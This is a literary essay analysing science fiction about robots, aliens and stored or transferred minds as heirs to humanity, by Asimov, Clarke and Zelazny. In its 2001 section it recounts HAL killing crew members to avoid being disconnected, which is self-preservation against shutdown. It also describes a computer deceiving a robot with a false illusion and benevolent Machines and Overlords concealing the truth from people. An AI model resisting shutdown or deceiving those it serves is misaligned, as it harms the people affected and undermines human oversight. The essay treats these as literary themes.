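In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), another robot wants to count as human, but he asks the humans and waits for their answer. Andrew Martin begins as a household servant. A fluke in his brain makes him a gifted woodcarver, and his owner lets him keep half the earnings. He offers his savings for his freedom and becomes the only free robot. Later he designs artificial organs, which prolong many people's lives, and has his own body rebuilt until it resembles a man's. An executive at the robot company tells him "You're better than a man" and says he is therefore aiming too low.

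Andrew's lawyers argue for his humanity indirectly. They refuse to pay a debt to somebody with an artificial heart, claiming that the creditor is no longer human, and deliberately lose the case in a way that makes the ruling as broad as possible. The World Court rules that a human remains human no matter how many parts are artificial, unless the brain is one of them. Andrew still has a robot's brain, so the ruling doesn't cover him.

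Andrew decides that people object less to what his brain is made of than to its never dying, so he arranges an operation that will slowly drain it. The robot surgeon refuses at first because the operation would harm him. Andrew replies that he is a robot, so the First Law does not protect him, and then gives the order so much like a man that the Second Law makes the surgeon obey.

The Third Law ought to stop Andrew himself, but he replies that giving up his hopes would be a greater death than losing his body. He obeys the Law by broadening the meaning of "existence" to include what he wants to be, just as the Machines broadened "human being" to include all humanity and the Georges broadened it to include themselves.

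Asimov says in a note in *The Complete Robot* (1982) that both late stories were attempts to see what the ultimate end of robotics might be. As a teenager he had sorted other people's robot stories into Robot-as-Menace and Robot-as-Pathos, and he came to think of his own robots as neither. He felt that these two stories had brought him back to those categories. He calls the one about the Georges clearly a Menace story, although he kept strictly to the Three Laws, and "The Bicentennial Man" even more clearly a Pathos story. The latter was his favorite of all his robot stories.

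In "The Bicentennial Man", Andrew wants to join humanity rather than replace it, and he will have no successors because the company stopped making brains like his once it saw what he could do, so this is not really an heir story. Unlike the guardians, Andrew leaves the final decision to humans, and he has to die to get the answer he wants. The World President declares him a man on his two hundredth birthday. On his deathbed he tries to make that his last thought, but he thinks instead of Little Miss, the girl in his first household for whom he made his first carving.

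## Clarke's Childhood's End: children who join a larger mind

The guardians in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) are aliens rather than machines, and most people would much rather live under them than under Williamson's humanoids. They are also preparing humanity for something that they keep secret for about a century. Clarke expanded the novel from an earlier story, "Guardian Angel", which became its first part.

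### The golden age

The United States and the Soviet Union are racing to the Moon when enormous ships appear over the world's great cities. The aliens, who become known as the Overlords, take charge through the United Nations. Karellen, the Supervisor for Earth, gives his orders to the Secretary-General, Rikki Stormgren, without letting Stormgren see him. He uses very little force. When one country fires a nuclear missile at a ship, the missile has no effect and Karellen ignores the attack. When a crowd at a bullfight breaks his rule against cruelty to animals, everybody there feels the bull's pain.

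The Overlords stay hidden for fifty years before Karellen walks out, carrying a human child on each arm. He has horns, leathery wings and a barbed tail, but by then people trust him so much that only a few faint.

War, poverty and most crime disappear. Automatic factories make ordinary goods practically free, so people work to buy luxuries or do not work at all. But the end of conflict also brings "the virtual end of creative art", and few scientists do original research, because the Overlords have probably found the answers already. Humans are not allowed to explore space, since Karellen has announced that "the stars are not for Man".

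Some artists set up an island colony, New Athens, to revive human culture. Samuelson (1973), in *Childhood's End: A Median Stage of Adolescence?*, points out that the colonists see no real value in what they create. The island proves useful mainly to the Overlords, who go there to watch its gifted children.

### The children change

George and Jean Greggson live in New Athens with their son Jeffrey and their baby, Jennifer. Jeffrey starts dreaming of other planets every night, and according to LitCharts' *Childhood's End* the dreams stay with him like real memories. Jennifer lies with her eyes closed and makes the objects around her float. Rashaverak, another Overlord, tells the parents that their children are no longer really human and will not be with them for long. Soon the same change happens to every child in the world. Karellen compares it to crystals forming in a saturated solution,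 where one nucleus sets off the rest.

In his last broadcast, Karellen explains why he came. The Overlords serve the Overmind, a being that left matter behind long ago and that he believes to be "the sum of many races". It wants to grow, and when it found that humanity was ready to join it, it sent the Overlords, who think of themselves as midwives and cannot join it themselves. They had to prevent a nuclear war and stop humans from studying psychic powers scientifically. SparkNotes quotes Karellen's warning that humanity might otherwise have become a "telepathic cancer", a danger to the rest of the universe.

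The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own, partly to protect them from the adults, including their parents. No more children are born. Many of the parents kill themselves, the people of New Athens blow up their island, and the rest of the human race dies out.

Jan Rodricks misses all this. He is a student who stowed away on an Overlord ship to see where it went, and he returns to Earth eighty years later, although he has spent only about four months travelling, by the figures in biblio-excerptise's *Childhood's End*. Time passes more slowly on a ship that moves at nearly the speed of light. (For its clocks to run 240 times slow, the ship must come within about a thousandth of one per cent of that speed.)

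Jan finds that he is the last man alive. About three hundred million children are left, naked and filthy, moving together in a dance that the Overlords have analysed at length without finding any meaning. At one point the children instantly kill all the plants and animals around them. The Overlords can only guess that other minds disturbed the children. When the children begin to play with the Moon's rotation, the Overlords decide to leave, and Jan stays behind to describe the end to them by radio. The children use up the whole Earth as fuel for their departure.

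### What the Overmind keeps

The Overlords conquer the Earth almost bloodlessly and then go home. Humanity's heirs are its children, who become a group mind. One of the Overlords explains the merger by comparing people's minds to islands, which look separate but rest on the same bedrock. If the sea drained away, all the rock would still be there, but it would form one continent instead of islands.

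Clarke's Overmind takes only the children and leaves behind everyone old enough to have many memories, whereas in "The Last Question" everyone still alive at the end merges with the computer. Jennifer can hardly have any memories. Jeffrey has a few, but his new ones are of planets he has never visited, so he seems to be receiving them from the Overmind. Clarke never shows the Overmind receiving anything from him. It may well have a complete record of life on Earth, but no one in the novel can know.

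The children lose their attachments before they join the larger mind. Samuelson mentions a scene in which Jeffrey's dog mourns for a master lost in his dreams. Jeffrey does not seem to notice that he has left the dog behind, whereas Fowler, in Simak's *City*, takes his dog with him to Jupiter.

The children keep one human trait, a psychic power that has always lain dormant in people. Jean Greggson has a little of it. But the children could inherit this ability without inheriting anything their parents wanted to do with it.

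### Overlords with human feelings

Jan finds the children's faces "emptier than the faces of the dead" and thinks even the Overlords are more human. By most tests he is right, since the Overlords are curious, dutiful and envious. Karellen has learned a lot of Finnish just to tease Stormgren, and near the end of their time together he disobeys his orders by letting Stormgren glimpse him. The Overlords' museum at home has a section on Earth, where Jan finds art treasures from a dozen centuries jumbled together with television sets and stone axes. He wonders whether the Overlords really understand human culture, but nobody else has kept any of it.

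Karellen compares his people to a tribe that has lived its whole life on a dusty plain, within sight of mountains it can never climb. They will go on serving the Overmind because they have no choice, but "even in that service they would not lose their souls."

The Overlords retain individuality, reason and affection, and are much closer to human values than the children are. But they didn't get any of this from humans, and would have had it if the Earth had never existed. With Williams's robots, it was hard to tell which values they had inherited from humans and which they merely happened to share. Clarke makes it easy, because the Overlords share human values but aren't humanity's heirs. The heirs are the children, who don't appear to share those values.

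"As far as anyone can see" is an important qualification. Candelaria's *The Overlord's Burden* quotes Goldman, who thinks a great many readers would choose the Overlords' fate over humanity's. Candelaria replies that Clarke leads them to that choice. Clarke takes us into Karellen's thoughts but describes the transformed children only from outside, and people concentrating on something difficult can also look vacant. The one good view from inside comes early, in Jeffrey's dreams, which Walton (2012), in *Wow! Wait, What?*, calls a "marvellous poetic sequence".

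None of the children comes back to report, as Fowler did from Jupiter. Huntington (1974), in *The Unity of Childhood's End*, contrasts them with the prisoner in Plato's allegory of the cave, who escapes, sees the sun, and has a duty to return and tell the others about it as best he can. In Clarke's novel, the children and those they leave behind have no way of talking to each other.

The dead plants and animals are harder to explain away than the children's blank faces. The children killed everything that lived near them, perhaps because it distracted them, whereas Karellen had opposed cruelty to animals and made the spectators at a bullfight feel the bull's pain.

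### Fulfilment

Huntington makes the best case for seeing the ending as a fulfilment. He finds two stages of progress in Clarke's fiction. In the first, people build better and better machines. This is worth doing, but it cannot go on forever, because a technology that meets every need also removes the reasons for inventing anything, as happens in the golden age. In the second, a greater power turns people into a higher kind of being. They can't make this change by their own efforts, and their technology only shows that they are fit to be chosen for it.

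On this account, the Overlords are what humanity would have become if it had stayed at the first stage, brilliant and decent but unable to advance. The children escape this fate, and the Overmind "conserves the human spirit as it destroys it". Huntington connects the title with St Paul's remark that when he became a man he put away childish things. The Book Catapult's *Childhood's End*, a bookshop page, reprints praise from C. S. Lewis, who was glad to find a modern author who saw that some things may have "a higher claim on humanity than its own 'survival.'"

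The comparison with growing up does not fit very well. An adult still remembers being a child and is usually still fond of his parents. Huntington also concedes that the novel's logic does not work, because humans stand as far below the Overlords as the Overlords do below the Overmind, yet humans can turn into the Overmind and Overlords can't. He thinks Clarke makes this contradiction succeed as art, and he may be right. But in that case "the human spirit" is part of the book's pattern, which doesn't tell a reader what has actually survived of George, Jean or Jeffrey.

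Lewis's point is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any part of humanity surviving. If something matters more than humanity, it could be right for humanity to make way for it. But we have no reason to think that the Overmind matters more. We learn that it is old, vast and powerful, and that it is trying to become more so. The Overlords, who have served it for ages, do not know its purpose.

### Extinction

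Literariness' *Analysis of Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (2025) compares humanity to salmon, which spawn and die once they have served their purpose. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because Clarke's humans, unlike salmon, do not leave offspring of their own kind.

Candelaria thinks the title is ironic, because readers expect humanity to grow up under the Overlords' care but instead see adults give way to children who have regressed. Cox-Strong, in *Utopian Wasteland*, argues that humanity has lost its future long before anybody dies. He calls the golden age a wasteland that comes before the catastrophe instead of after it, because nothing people do in it can lead anywhere.

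The strongest evidence against reading the ending as a fulfilment is probably the Overlords' appearance. They look like the Devil, and near the end Rashaverak tells Jan that the legend of the Devil was a premonition, not a memory of an ancient visit by the Overlords, as people had assumed. He explains that humanity's memory is somehow independent of time, and that the shock of its end echoed back to the beginning of its history. If so, the end was so dreadful that people feared it for thousands of years beforehand and pictured evil in the shape of the creatures who would be there when it came.

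All the terror may have come from the parents. Samuelson also objects, following the critic Damon Knight, that medieval Europeans put the horned Devil together from bits of pagan myth, so he can't be a memory that all peoples share. This makes Clarke's explanation wrong as history, but it doesn't change what he wanted it to do.

The ending has horrified Walton since she read the book at twelve, but her husband, who also read it at twelve, has always thought it a happy one. She believes Clarke meant it to be positive but also saw its horror. In the comments under her review, James Davis Nicoll observes that the dinner in his oven could also become part of something greater when he eats it. Another reader says the book means a lot to gay friends who first read it before coming out, because it showed them that gaining some great goods means losing the good you already have.

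Both comments are fair, but they differ in whether anyone survives to benefit. A person who gives up a safe life for a better one does, and a dinner does not. Clarke gives no sign that Jeffrey is still there to enjoy being the Overmind, and several signs that he has gone. In a line that *Childhood's End: Human Nature and Utopia* (2016) highlights, Clarke calls the scene an end that "repudiated optimism and pessimism alike". But on the evidence he gives, every human person in the novel is lost, and this is a case of value loss unless the Overmind cares about something that nobody has detected.

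### How benevolent the Overlords are

When rebels kidnap Stormgren, he challenges them to name one thing the Overlords have done that was not, in the end, beneficial, and they can't. Wainwright, who leads the peaceful opposition, admits that the Overlords have brought security and prosperity but objects that "they have taken our liberty."

Neither man knows what the Overlords are for. As Samuelson recounts, they change their story as they go along:

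1. They have come to keep humanity from destroying itself, and humans will never reach the stars.
2. The Overmind sent them to look after the children's transformation.
3. They have also been studying the transformation for purposes of their own.

Each version leaves out what people would most have wanted to know, though hardly any of this is a plain lie. Even the part about the stars may be true, since the children who get there are arguably no longer "Man".

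Cox-Strong concludes that the Overlords are never benevolent and that their kindness hides something "mostly malevolent". He criticises an earlier scholar, Mark Hillegas, for crediting them with preventing a possible nuclear war while overlooking the actual destruction of the Earth. He is right that good treatment does not prove good will. Nicoll wonders if the Overlords see humans as working dogs see sheep. But malevolence is the wrong word for the Overlords' attitude, since they take no pleasure in the deaths, gain only some data from them, and seem to be the only ones left to mourn.

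How we judge the Overlords depends largely on whether the children would have changed anyway. If so, the Overlords resemble a doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis and keeps the patient comfortable, which many doctors in 1953 considered decent. If the Overlords caused the change, they are more like farmers. Karellen's account supports both readings. The Overmind noticed that humanity was ready, so the change was already coming, but it sent the Overlords to prepare people, so the change apparently needed some help.

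The secrecy did harm in either case. Some couples would surely have decided not to have children if they had known, and the human race might have liked to choose how to spend its last century. The Overlords could answer that people were happier not knowing, the same excuse the Machines had in "The Evitable Conflict". The Overlords have better evidence for it, because the people of New Athens blew themselves up after they learned the truth.

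Unlike the Machines, the Overlords do not work for humanity. Karellen tells Stormgren that he is a civil servant administering a colonial policy he had no hand in shaping. Candelaria takes him at his word and reads the novel as a defence of the British Empire, which had lost India only six years before the book was published. The Overlords broadcast in perfect English and rule through existing institutions, as British officials liked to do. Karellen is fond of Stormgren as a man is fond of an intelligent dog, and Stormgren is touched by his affection. The parallels are convincing, and Clarke draws some of them himself, but the novel is hard to read as a defence of empire because all the Overlords' subjects die.

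"Considerate" might describe the Overlords better than "benevolent". They take great care not to hurt anyone unnecessarily, but the Overmind, which they serve, decides what is necessary.

### The disclaimer

The paperback edition opened with an odd notice: "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." Samuelson guessed that Clarke was uneasy about making science fiction readers choose between the Overlords' lonely reason and a mystical surrender to the Overmind, neither of which would suit them.

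Clarke later gave a simpler reason, in a foreword to the 1990 edition. Shortly before the novel, he had published *The Exploration of Space*, a cheerful book about humanity's future among the planets and stars. In the novel, the stars were not for Man, and he did not want readers to think he had changed his mind. Such a change would have been awkward because he was then chairman of the British Interplanetary Society.

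By 1990 Clarke was embarrassed by a different part of the novel, its treatment of psychic powers. He had been quite impressed by the evidence for them when he wrote the book, but had since become an almost complete sceptic, and he said he would now like the disclaimer to cover nearly all of the paranormal instead. A reviewer at Slashdot also noticed from the new introduction how far Clarke had moved from the book.

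Clarke drafted two endings in 1953 and had trouble choosing between them. He disowned the ban on space travel in one version of his disclaimer and the telepathy in a later one, but neither would settle the argument between Walton and her husband.

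## Clarke's minds that move into machines and then leave matter

Clarke published another novel in 1953, *Against the Fall of Night*, and rewrote it as *The City and the Stars* (1956). Many critics still rank it with *Childhood's End* as his best work, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke, Arthur C*. In *Childhood's End* the children vanish into the Overmind, and no one can find out what became of them. In *The City and the Stars* and some of Clarke's later fiction, people outlast their bodies by more technical means, as records in a computer, as machines or as patterns of radiation. Most of them remain separate individuals, so it makes sense to ask whether they are still the same people afterward.

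### A city that keeps its people on file

*The City and the Stars* takes place more than two billion years from now. The oceans have dried up, and the people of Diaspar believe that theirs is the last city on Earth. Each citizen walks out of the Hall of Creation in a nearly adult body instead of being born, and two guardians look after him until his memories of earlier lives return. He lives for about a thousand years, then deletes the memories he doesn't want to keep and goes back to the Hall. The Central Computer dissolves his body, stores the pattern of his mind, and builds him another body perhaps a hundred thousand years later. Only about one citizen in a hundred is alive at any time.

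Jeserac, tutor to the young hero, Alvin, explains that a human being is a pattern, like any other object, and that their ancestors learned to record the pattern and rebuild the person from it. He adds that in nature a single cell already holds a man's pattern. That isn't quite right, because a cell carries instructions for growing a brain but none of the brain's later memories. Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013) mentions that biology plays no significant part in the story, a gap that led Clarke and the novelist Gregory Benford to produce a sequel in 1990.

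Clarke was more interested in information theory. In a preface of 1955, as Centauri Dreams recounts, he credited developments in that subject with making him rethink the future course of humanity. The American engineer Claude Shannon had founded it in 1948. He measured information in bits, and picking out one of W equally likely possibilities takes

log₂ W

bits. A chessboard has 64 squares, so finding the one somebody is thinking of takes six bits, or six yes-or-no questions that each halve the board. The formula is close to Boltzmann's for entropy, which also counts arrangements. Nothing in it depends on what the answers are written on. Six bits are the same six bits in ink, in magnets or in a crystal, and this makes it natural to think of a person as something that could change materials.

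Information can also outlast the material that holds it. Suppose each stored bit has a one per cent chance of going wrong in a year. If the machine keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it gets the bit wrong only when at least two copies fail. The chance of that is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance that one copy fails, which gives about 0.0003 a year, or once in 3,400 years. Each year the machine can rewrite any bad copy to match the other two, so errors don't pile up. Clarke doesn't describe how the Central Computer checks its records, but a method like this would let them survive for a billion years, even though the parts that store them would wear out sooner.

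The Memory Banks hold the pattern of the city as well as its people, and "eternity circuits" keep the streets and buildings true to it. The circuits protect Diaspar from decay but also prevent it from changing, because they cannot distinguish an improvement from damage. They also preserve things its people have forgotten. Alvin finds his way out by running a model of Diaspar backwards through time until an old transport system appears. A plot summary from the reference publisher EBSCO notes that the rails still exist because the eternity circuits maintain them.

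The designers allowed for some disorder. The computer never releases the same mixture of people twice, and there is a citizen called the Jester whose job is to upset everyone from time to time. Khedron, the present Jester, helps Alvin at first, but when the city really begins to change, he is so frightened that he has himself put back into storage.

### Whether Jeserac comes back

The philosopher John Locke argued in 1694 that a person extends as far back as his memory does. Jeserac passes this test from one life to the next, but he probably fails it over Diaspar's whole history, because each Jeserac deletes some of the memories he inherited, even though the city's storage works perfectly. If he keeps 99 per cent of his old memories each time, he still has about 37 per cent of those from his first life after a hundred lives, but less than one part in twenty thousand after a thousand. At one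 life every hundred thousand years, a thousand lives take a hundred million years, and the city is about ten times as old.

A defender of Locke could reply that overlapping memories are enough. An old man may remember being a soldier but have forgotten being the boy the soldier remembered, and most of us would still call all three the same person.

Copying is a harder problem. Nothing in Clarke's account seems to prevent the Central Computer from making two Jeseracs at once. Both would remember the same past, but they would soon disagree about something, so they could not be the same man. If neither is the original, then a single new Jeserac, made in the same way, may not be the original either. Anyone who insists that the single one is Jeserac must accept that Jeserac's survival depends on whether the machine also made another man.

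This may not matter much. Bodies replace most of their material over the years, and what people want from survival may be that somebody carries on with their memories, friendships and plans. Jeserac seems to feel this way. He expects only that as much of him as he wishes to save will still exist, and he isn't worried.

The people of Diaspar believe that Invaders once drove humanity back from the stars and spared it on condition that it never left Earth again, and they are all terrified of going outside. The Invaders turn out to be a myth. Shalmirane, the fortress where humanity supposedly made its last stand, was really used to destroy the Moon when it was about to hit the Earth. Most of the galaxy's people had left on a great voyage, and the ancestors of Diaspar were among those who turned their backs on the universe. Unlike the machines with the harbour lamp, which lost the reason for their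 rule by accident, the people of Diaspar have kept their rule for a billion years while believing a false reason for it.

Alvin is a Unique, one of only fifteen people in that time whom the computer has created from scratch. He is the only living citizen with no earlier lives to remember, and he has no fear of the outside. He wants to see the stars, as humans did before Diaspar existed.

Storage does not explain all of Diaspar's problems. Alvin discovers a second community, Lys, where telepathic people live among trees and villages, have children, and die. It is just as closed as Diaspar. All fourteen earlier Uniques reached it and never went home, and its leaders try to control Alvin's mind to keep their secret. Weimer, in *Two Improvised Fugues* (2018), finds both places flawed and in need of each other. Fear seems to have stopped both societies from changing. Storage makes that fear harder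 to get rid of, because it keeps bringing back the same frightened people, who rarely meet anyone brought up differently.

### What Clarke changed between the two versions

Clarke began the first version of *The City and the Stars* in 1937 and finished it in 1946. Campbell turned it down, and *Startling Stories* printed it in November 1948. The biographer Neil McAleer estimates that about three-quarters of the prose in the rewritten novel is new. Gnome Press' *Against the Fall of Night* quotes a newspaper reviewer who dismissed the rewritten novel as "a first faltering effort", though Clarke had been working on the story for nearly twenty years.

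| | *Against the Fall of Night* | *The City and the Stars* |
|---|---|---|
| How citizens last | They are immortal | The computer stores and reissues them |
| Last new person before Alvin | 7,000 years ago | At least ten million years ago |
| What runs the city | The Master Robots | The Central Computer |
| Alvin's helper | Rorden, keeper of the records | Khedron, the Jester |
| How Alvin gets the secret from the robot | The Master Robots copy it without its orders | The Central Computer deceives it |

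The first row shows the biggest change. In the original version, the immortals go on living, which very good medicine is enough to explain, and they have grown old and set in their ways. In the rewrite, they are young again every hundred thousand years and still nothing changes, so Clarke needed a better reason for the stagnation than old age, and the stored pattern gave him one.

He also added the scene that opens the novel, in which Alvin and his friends share an artificial adventure and Alvin ruins it by trying to leave the cave they are in. The computer has made no provision for anyone who wants to get out. (Clarke was not the first to write about such machines. Alvaro Zinos-Amaro, in a comment under *Two Improvised Fugues*, describes a 1930 story by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt whose characters give up their senses for recorded lives.)

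The two versions of the robot scene raise the question of copying more directly than anything that happens to Jeserac. A dead religious teacher called the Master has left a robot with orders to tell nobody what it knows. In the first version, the Master Robots make a duplicate that has all its knowledge but not the order. The duplicate takes Alvin to the Master's ship, while the original keeps the secret. It is easier to treat these as two robots, one of which has inherited the Master's knowledge without any duty to him. Anyone who thinks a copied mind is the same mind must say that a single robot was loyal and disloyal at once.

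In the rewrite there is only one robot. It has orders to stay silent until the return of the Great Ones, whom the Master's religion awaited, so the Central Computer shows it a convincing illusion of their arrival. The robot obeys its orders until it believes they have been fulfilled, then reveals everything. Clarke knew more about information by then, and he left the robot's values alone and had the computer falsify its beliefs. Diaspar's founders had deceived their descendants in much the same way.

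Many readers prefer the earlier book. Walton, in *The Poetry of Deep Time* (2008), admires its sense of an enormous stretch of time, in a city where nobody knows how the computers or even the moving walkways work. A commenter on her piece retells Clarke's story of a doctor and a patient who had read different versions, discussed the book, and each concluded that the other was crazy.

### Two minds that never had bodies

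The citizens of Diaspar return to flesh each time. Long before, the Galactic Empire, a civilisation of many species, set out to build a mind without a body. Its thinkers had noticed that every species pictures the universe according to its own body and senses, and they reasoned that only a bodiless mind could see the universe as it is.

Their first success, the Mad Mind, was immensely powerful and insane. It devastated much of the galaxy before the Empire shut it inside an artificial star called the Black Sun. Their second was Vanamonde, who can move instantly to any point in space and remembers more than any human archive holds, but has the character of a small child. Alvin finds him on a journey to the centre of the galaxy, and the telepaths of Lys learn the true history of humanity by searching his memory.

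Campbell had used the same sequence in "The Last Evolution", where F-2 needed two attempts to make a safe machine of pure force. A reader commenting under *The Poetry of Deep Time* lists Campbell's stories among the influences on Clarke's novel. Clarke doesn't explain what the makers got right the second time any better than Campbell did.

The Empire's reasoning has a gap that may explain the first disaster. A body probably does distort a creature's view of the universe, but it also gives the creature needs, and through them some idea of what hunger or a ruined planet means to others. The Mad Mind needed neither food nor ground to stand on, so it could wreck the galaxy without harming itself.

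Vanamonde doesn't need these things either, yet he is friendly. In the 1953 version he has been waiting for his makers to return, and he takes to Alvin because he thinks Alvin is one of them. It is hard to tell whether he also shares any of the Empire's aims. The Empire wanted understanding, and he has a great deal of knowledge but very little understanding so far. No one moved into him to survive, but he may be an heir in the way that Simak's dogs are, inheriting what his elders left behind. Alvin's friend Hilvar foresees that the Black Sun will fail at the end of time and that Vanamonde will have to fight what comes out. Until then his good nature is largely untested, because his wishes have hardly ever conflicted with anyone else's.

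### From flesh to metal to light

In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Clarke wrote alongside Stanley Kubrick's film, members of an alien species voluntarily leave their bodies in stages. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *2001* calls the film's last moments unintelligible without Clarke's text, which Kubrick held back until three months after the film's release.

Three million years ago, when these aliens were still creatures of flesh, they visited Earth and left a monolith that taught starving ape-men to use tools. Once they could build machines better than their bodies, they moved their brains, and later only their thoughts, into the machines. Clarke writes, "They no longer built spaceships. They *were* spaceships." The aliens then learned to store knowledge in the structure of space and their thoughts in "frozen lattices of light", and gave up machines as well. *3001: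 The Final Odyssey* (1997) repeats the passage with small changes. The mechanical bodies, metal and plastic in the 1968 version, are now metal and gemstone.

The first of these moves is the least doubtful, because the brain stays the same when it wakes up in a new body. Moving only the thoughts raises Jeserac's difficulty again. Clarke adds that when the aliens finally became radiation, the machines they had abandoned twitched for a while before rusting. He calls the twitching mindless but gives no evidence that it was.

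The aliens' aims survived their changes of form remarkably well, whether or not the aliens survived as persons. They had found nothing in the galaxy more precious than mind, so they encouraged it wherever they could, and as beings of light they still watch over the experiments their ancestors began in the flesh. Their purpose is not entirely gentle, since they sometimes weed out what they have planted. In Diaspar, the bodies and many of the memories survive, but the old aim of exploring does not. The difference may be that the aliens went on dealing with other worlds and so still had a use for a purpose, while Diaspar had sealed itself off from anything that might require one.

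David Bowman, the last survivor of a mission to Saturn, is one of the later results. A monolith on the moon Iapetus carries him across the galaxy to an imitation hotel suite, where he falls asleep. As his life runs backwards in his mind, something removes his memories for safekeeping, and at the end a baby opens its eyes. If the baby has those memories intact, Bowman has kept more of himself than Jeserac does between lives, although LitCharts' summary of the chapter makes the change sound like a death followed by a birth, with one David Bowman ceasing to exist as another becomes immortal.

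Unlike the children who join the Overmind, Bowman stays a single person and comes home. His first act as the Star-Child is to detonate a nuclear weapon in orbit above the Earth. Clarke explains that he would prefer a cleaner sky, although the act looks like mercy. He is now master of the world and not quite sure what to do next. Moon-Watcher, the leading ape-man, had the same thought in almost the same words three million years earlier, just after killing a rival with his new club. A monolith experiments on each of them, and neither has any say in it. EBSCO also compares the two because of these experiments.

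HAL 9000, the computer on Bowman's ship, never receives such a chance. HAL exists to gather information and report it accurately, but his superiors have ordered him to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and the conflict makes him unreliable. He has never slept and does not know, as every citizen of Diaspar does, that a mind can stop and start again. When he learns that the men may disconnect him, he takes this to mean death and kills to prevent it. Bowman removes HAL's memory a block at a time until he is back at his first lessons. A few chapters later Bowman loses his own memory in the same way, but somebody keeps a copy of it.

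### Howard Falcon between two worlds

Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* connects the aliens' history with Clarke's interest in artificial body parts, which he thought might one day lead people to discard flesh completely. In "A Meeting with Medusa" (1971), most of one man's body is already artificial. The podcast Classic SF with Andy Johnson notes that the story won the Nebula Award for best novella, one of science fiction's main prizes.

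Howard Falcon captains a giant airship that crashes, and he takes more than a year to recover. Some years later he flies a balloon alone into the atmosphere of Jupiter, where he meets living things, including enormous floating jellyfish-like creatures called medusas. In an interview with the science fiction magazine Lightspeed, a co-writer of a later sequel traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought the middle layers of Jupiter's clouds might be mild enough for life.

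Clarke doesn't reveal how the surgeons saved Falcon until the end of the story. A metal cylinder with its own life support has replaced his body, and he can walk on the Moon without a spacesuit. By then, readers have probably taken him for an ordinary, rather solitary man. This is a good argument that he is still the same person, and a better one than any Clarke gives for Bowman, because readers accept Falcon before they know his identity is in question. He has also kept his own brain throughout. In its blurb for the sequel, the bookseller Readers Paradise takes the opposite view, that technology brought him back "Not as himself".

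The blurb is partly right about Falcon's loyalties, because he feels his kinship with the human race weakening. He has begun to think that bodies which need air and cannot tolerate radiation do not belong beyond the Earth, the Moon and Mars. He came to this view after the crash by living in a body that copes easily with space, not because a surgeon gave him the idea. A mind can survive its transfer intact and still change its values afterwards just because different things have become easy or hard for it.

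Falcon keeps dreaming about a superchimp, an ape bred to work for humans, which he met in terror on the falling airship. He comes to understand that he still remembers it because it was neither man nor beast, and he too is between two kinds of being. He believes that machines will one day replace humans as the masters of space, as Clarke himself argued in an essay on human obsolescence. He also believes that both sides will need him as an ambassador in the difficult centuries before then, and he expects to be immortal, so he can be patient. But he already thinks that humans should stay closer to home, and this low opinion of them might make him a poor choice to represent them.

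## Machines of the 1960s and 1970s that study, copy or forget humans

Howard Falcon is a man slowly turning into a machine. Five years earlier, Roger Zelazny had written about a machine trying to become human on an Earth where hardly anything human is left to imitate.

In Campbell's "The Last Evolution", F-2 honoured his makers as a matter of course, but from the late 1950s some writers stopped assuming that machines would. Zelazny's machine has to dig up what it knows about humans, Brian Aldiss's machines start a war as soon as the humans seem to have gone, Stanisław Lem's robots tell horror stories about them, and Poul Anderson's have never heard of them. How much of humanity the machines keep depends largely on whether they inherit it through copying, programming, reasoning or natural selection, with copying preserving the most and selection the least.

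### Frost and the piece of ice

In Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry" (1966, reprinted 1967), humans died out long ago, and two computers are still rebuilding the Earth for them. Solcom runs the work from orbit, and Divcom, deep underground, had orders to take over if Solcom was damaged. A stray missile damaged Solcom, which then repaired itself. The two have argued ever since about whether the order meant any damage or only damage beyond repair, and each tears down what the other builds.

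Frost, a silver-blue cube forty feet on a side, runs the northern hemisphere for Solcom. A solar flare disrupted Solcom while it was building him, and he has an unexplained need to work at full capacity all the time. His duties fill only a few hours a day, so he takes up the study of Man as a hobby. After a century of digging, his collection includes several bathtubs, seventeen buttons and half a toilet seat.

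Mordel, a small robot who works for Divcom, brings Frost books and argues with him. Mordel pulls a piece of ice out of the snow. Frost can state its composition, size, weight and temperature, which no man could do by looking at it, but a man would know that it was cold. Frost answers that if he knew the temperature below which people call things cold, he would know cold too. Mordel says that this would be just another measurement, and that Frost would know when people felt cold without feeling it himself.

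The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar argument famous in 1982. He imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something. Some philosophers reply that she only gains a new way of thinking about facts she already knew. Frost takes a more practical approach and bets that with enough data he can become a man.

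The robot Frost makes a bet with Divcom that resembles Faust's. Divcom will show Frost everything that remains of humanity, and if Frost ever concludes that he cannot become a man, he must serve Divcom for as long as he functions. Frost reads 100 to 150 of the surviving books a week for a little over a century, at least half a million in all.

Reading the books doesn't make Frost a man, so he builds himself organs for sight, hearing, smell and taste. He watches a sunset in California and reports that it was "Like a sunrise, in reverse." He carves an exact copy of a statue, and Mordel tells him that a copy isn't art. He then carves a plain cube as a self-portrait. Next he paints a lake with eight arms, varying the colours and sizes at random, and finishes in under two hours. After nearly a century, Divcom decides that the painting isn't art either.

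All these attempts copy what goes into a person or what comes out, but not what happens in between. Frost copies that part in his last attempt. He finds seventeen people frozen under the polar ice, grows new bodies from their surviving cells, and transfers his awareness into one of the bodies for five minutes.

### What Frost loses and gains

The man on the table screams, falls off, cries, and manages to say "I – fear!" Back in his own circuits, Frost complains of light, noise and smells, and of having nothing he could measure. He says that he has failed and that nothing matters. Under the bargain, he now belongs to Divcom. But Beta, the machine that runs the southern hemisphere, asks whether anything except a man can know despair, which makes Frost's admission of failure the best evidence that he succeeded.

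The machines get more evidence a moment later from an old ore-crusher that wanders the Earth carrying the bones of the last man, whom it killed by accident. Every machine has to stop and hear its story, because the bones give its words the force of a human order. After an earlier meeting, Frost said the ore-crusher would have recognized him if he were a man, and he smashed his new eyes. Now Frost tells it to go and crush ore, and it puts down the bones and leaves.

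Frost's despair counts against Mordel's argument, because he is back in his molecular circuits when he feels it. Apparently a machine can have a human feeling, at least once it has learned what one is like. Smashing the eyes also seems to show feeling, and that happened before he had a body.

The machines put Frost back even though he begs them not to. Like Asimov's robots, they rank a human's life above a human's orders, so their first act toward the new man is to overrule him for his own good. Frost has only machines to judge him, and they declare him human against his will, whereas Andrew in "The Bicentennial Man" asked people to declare him human.

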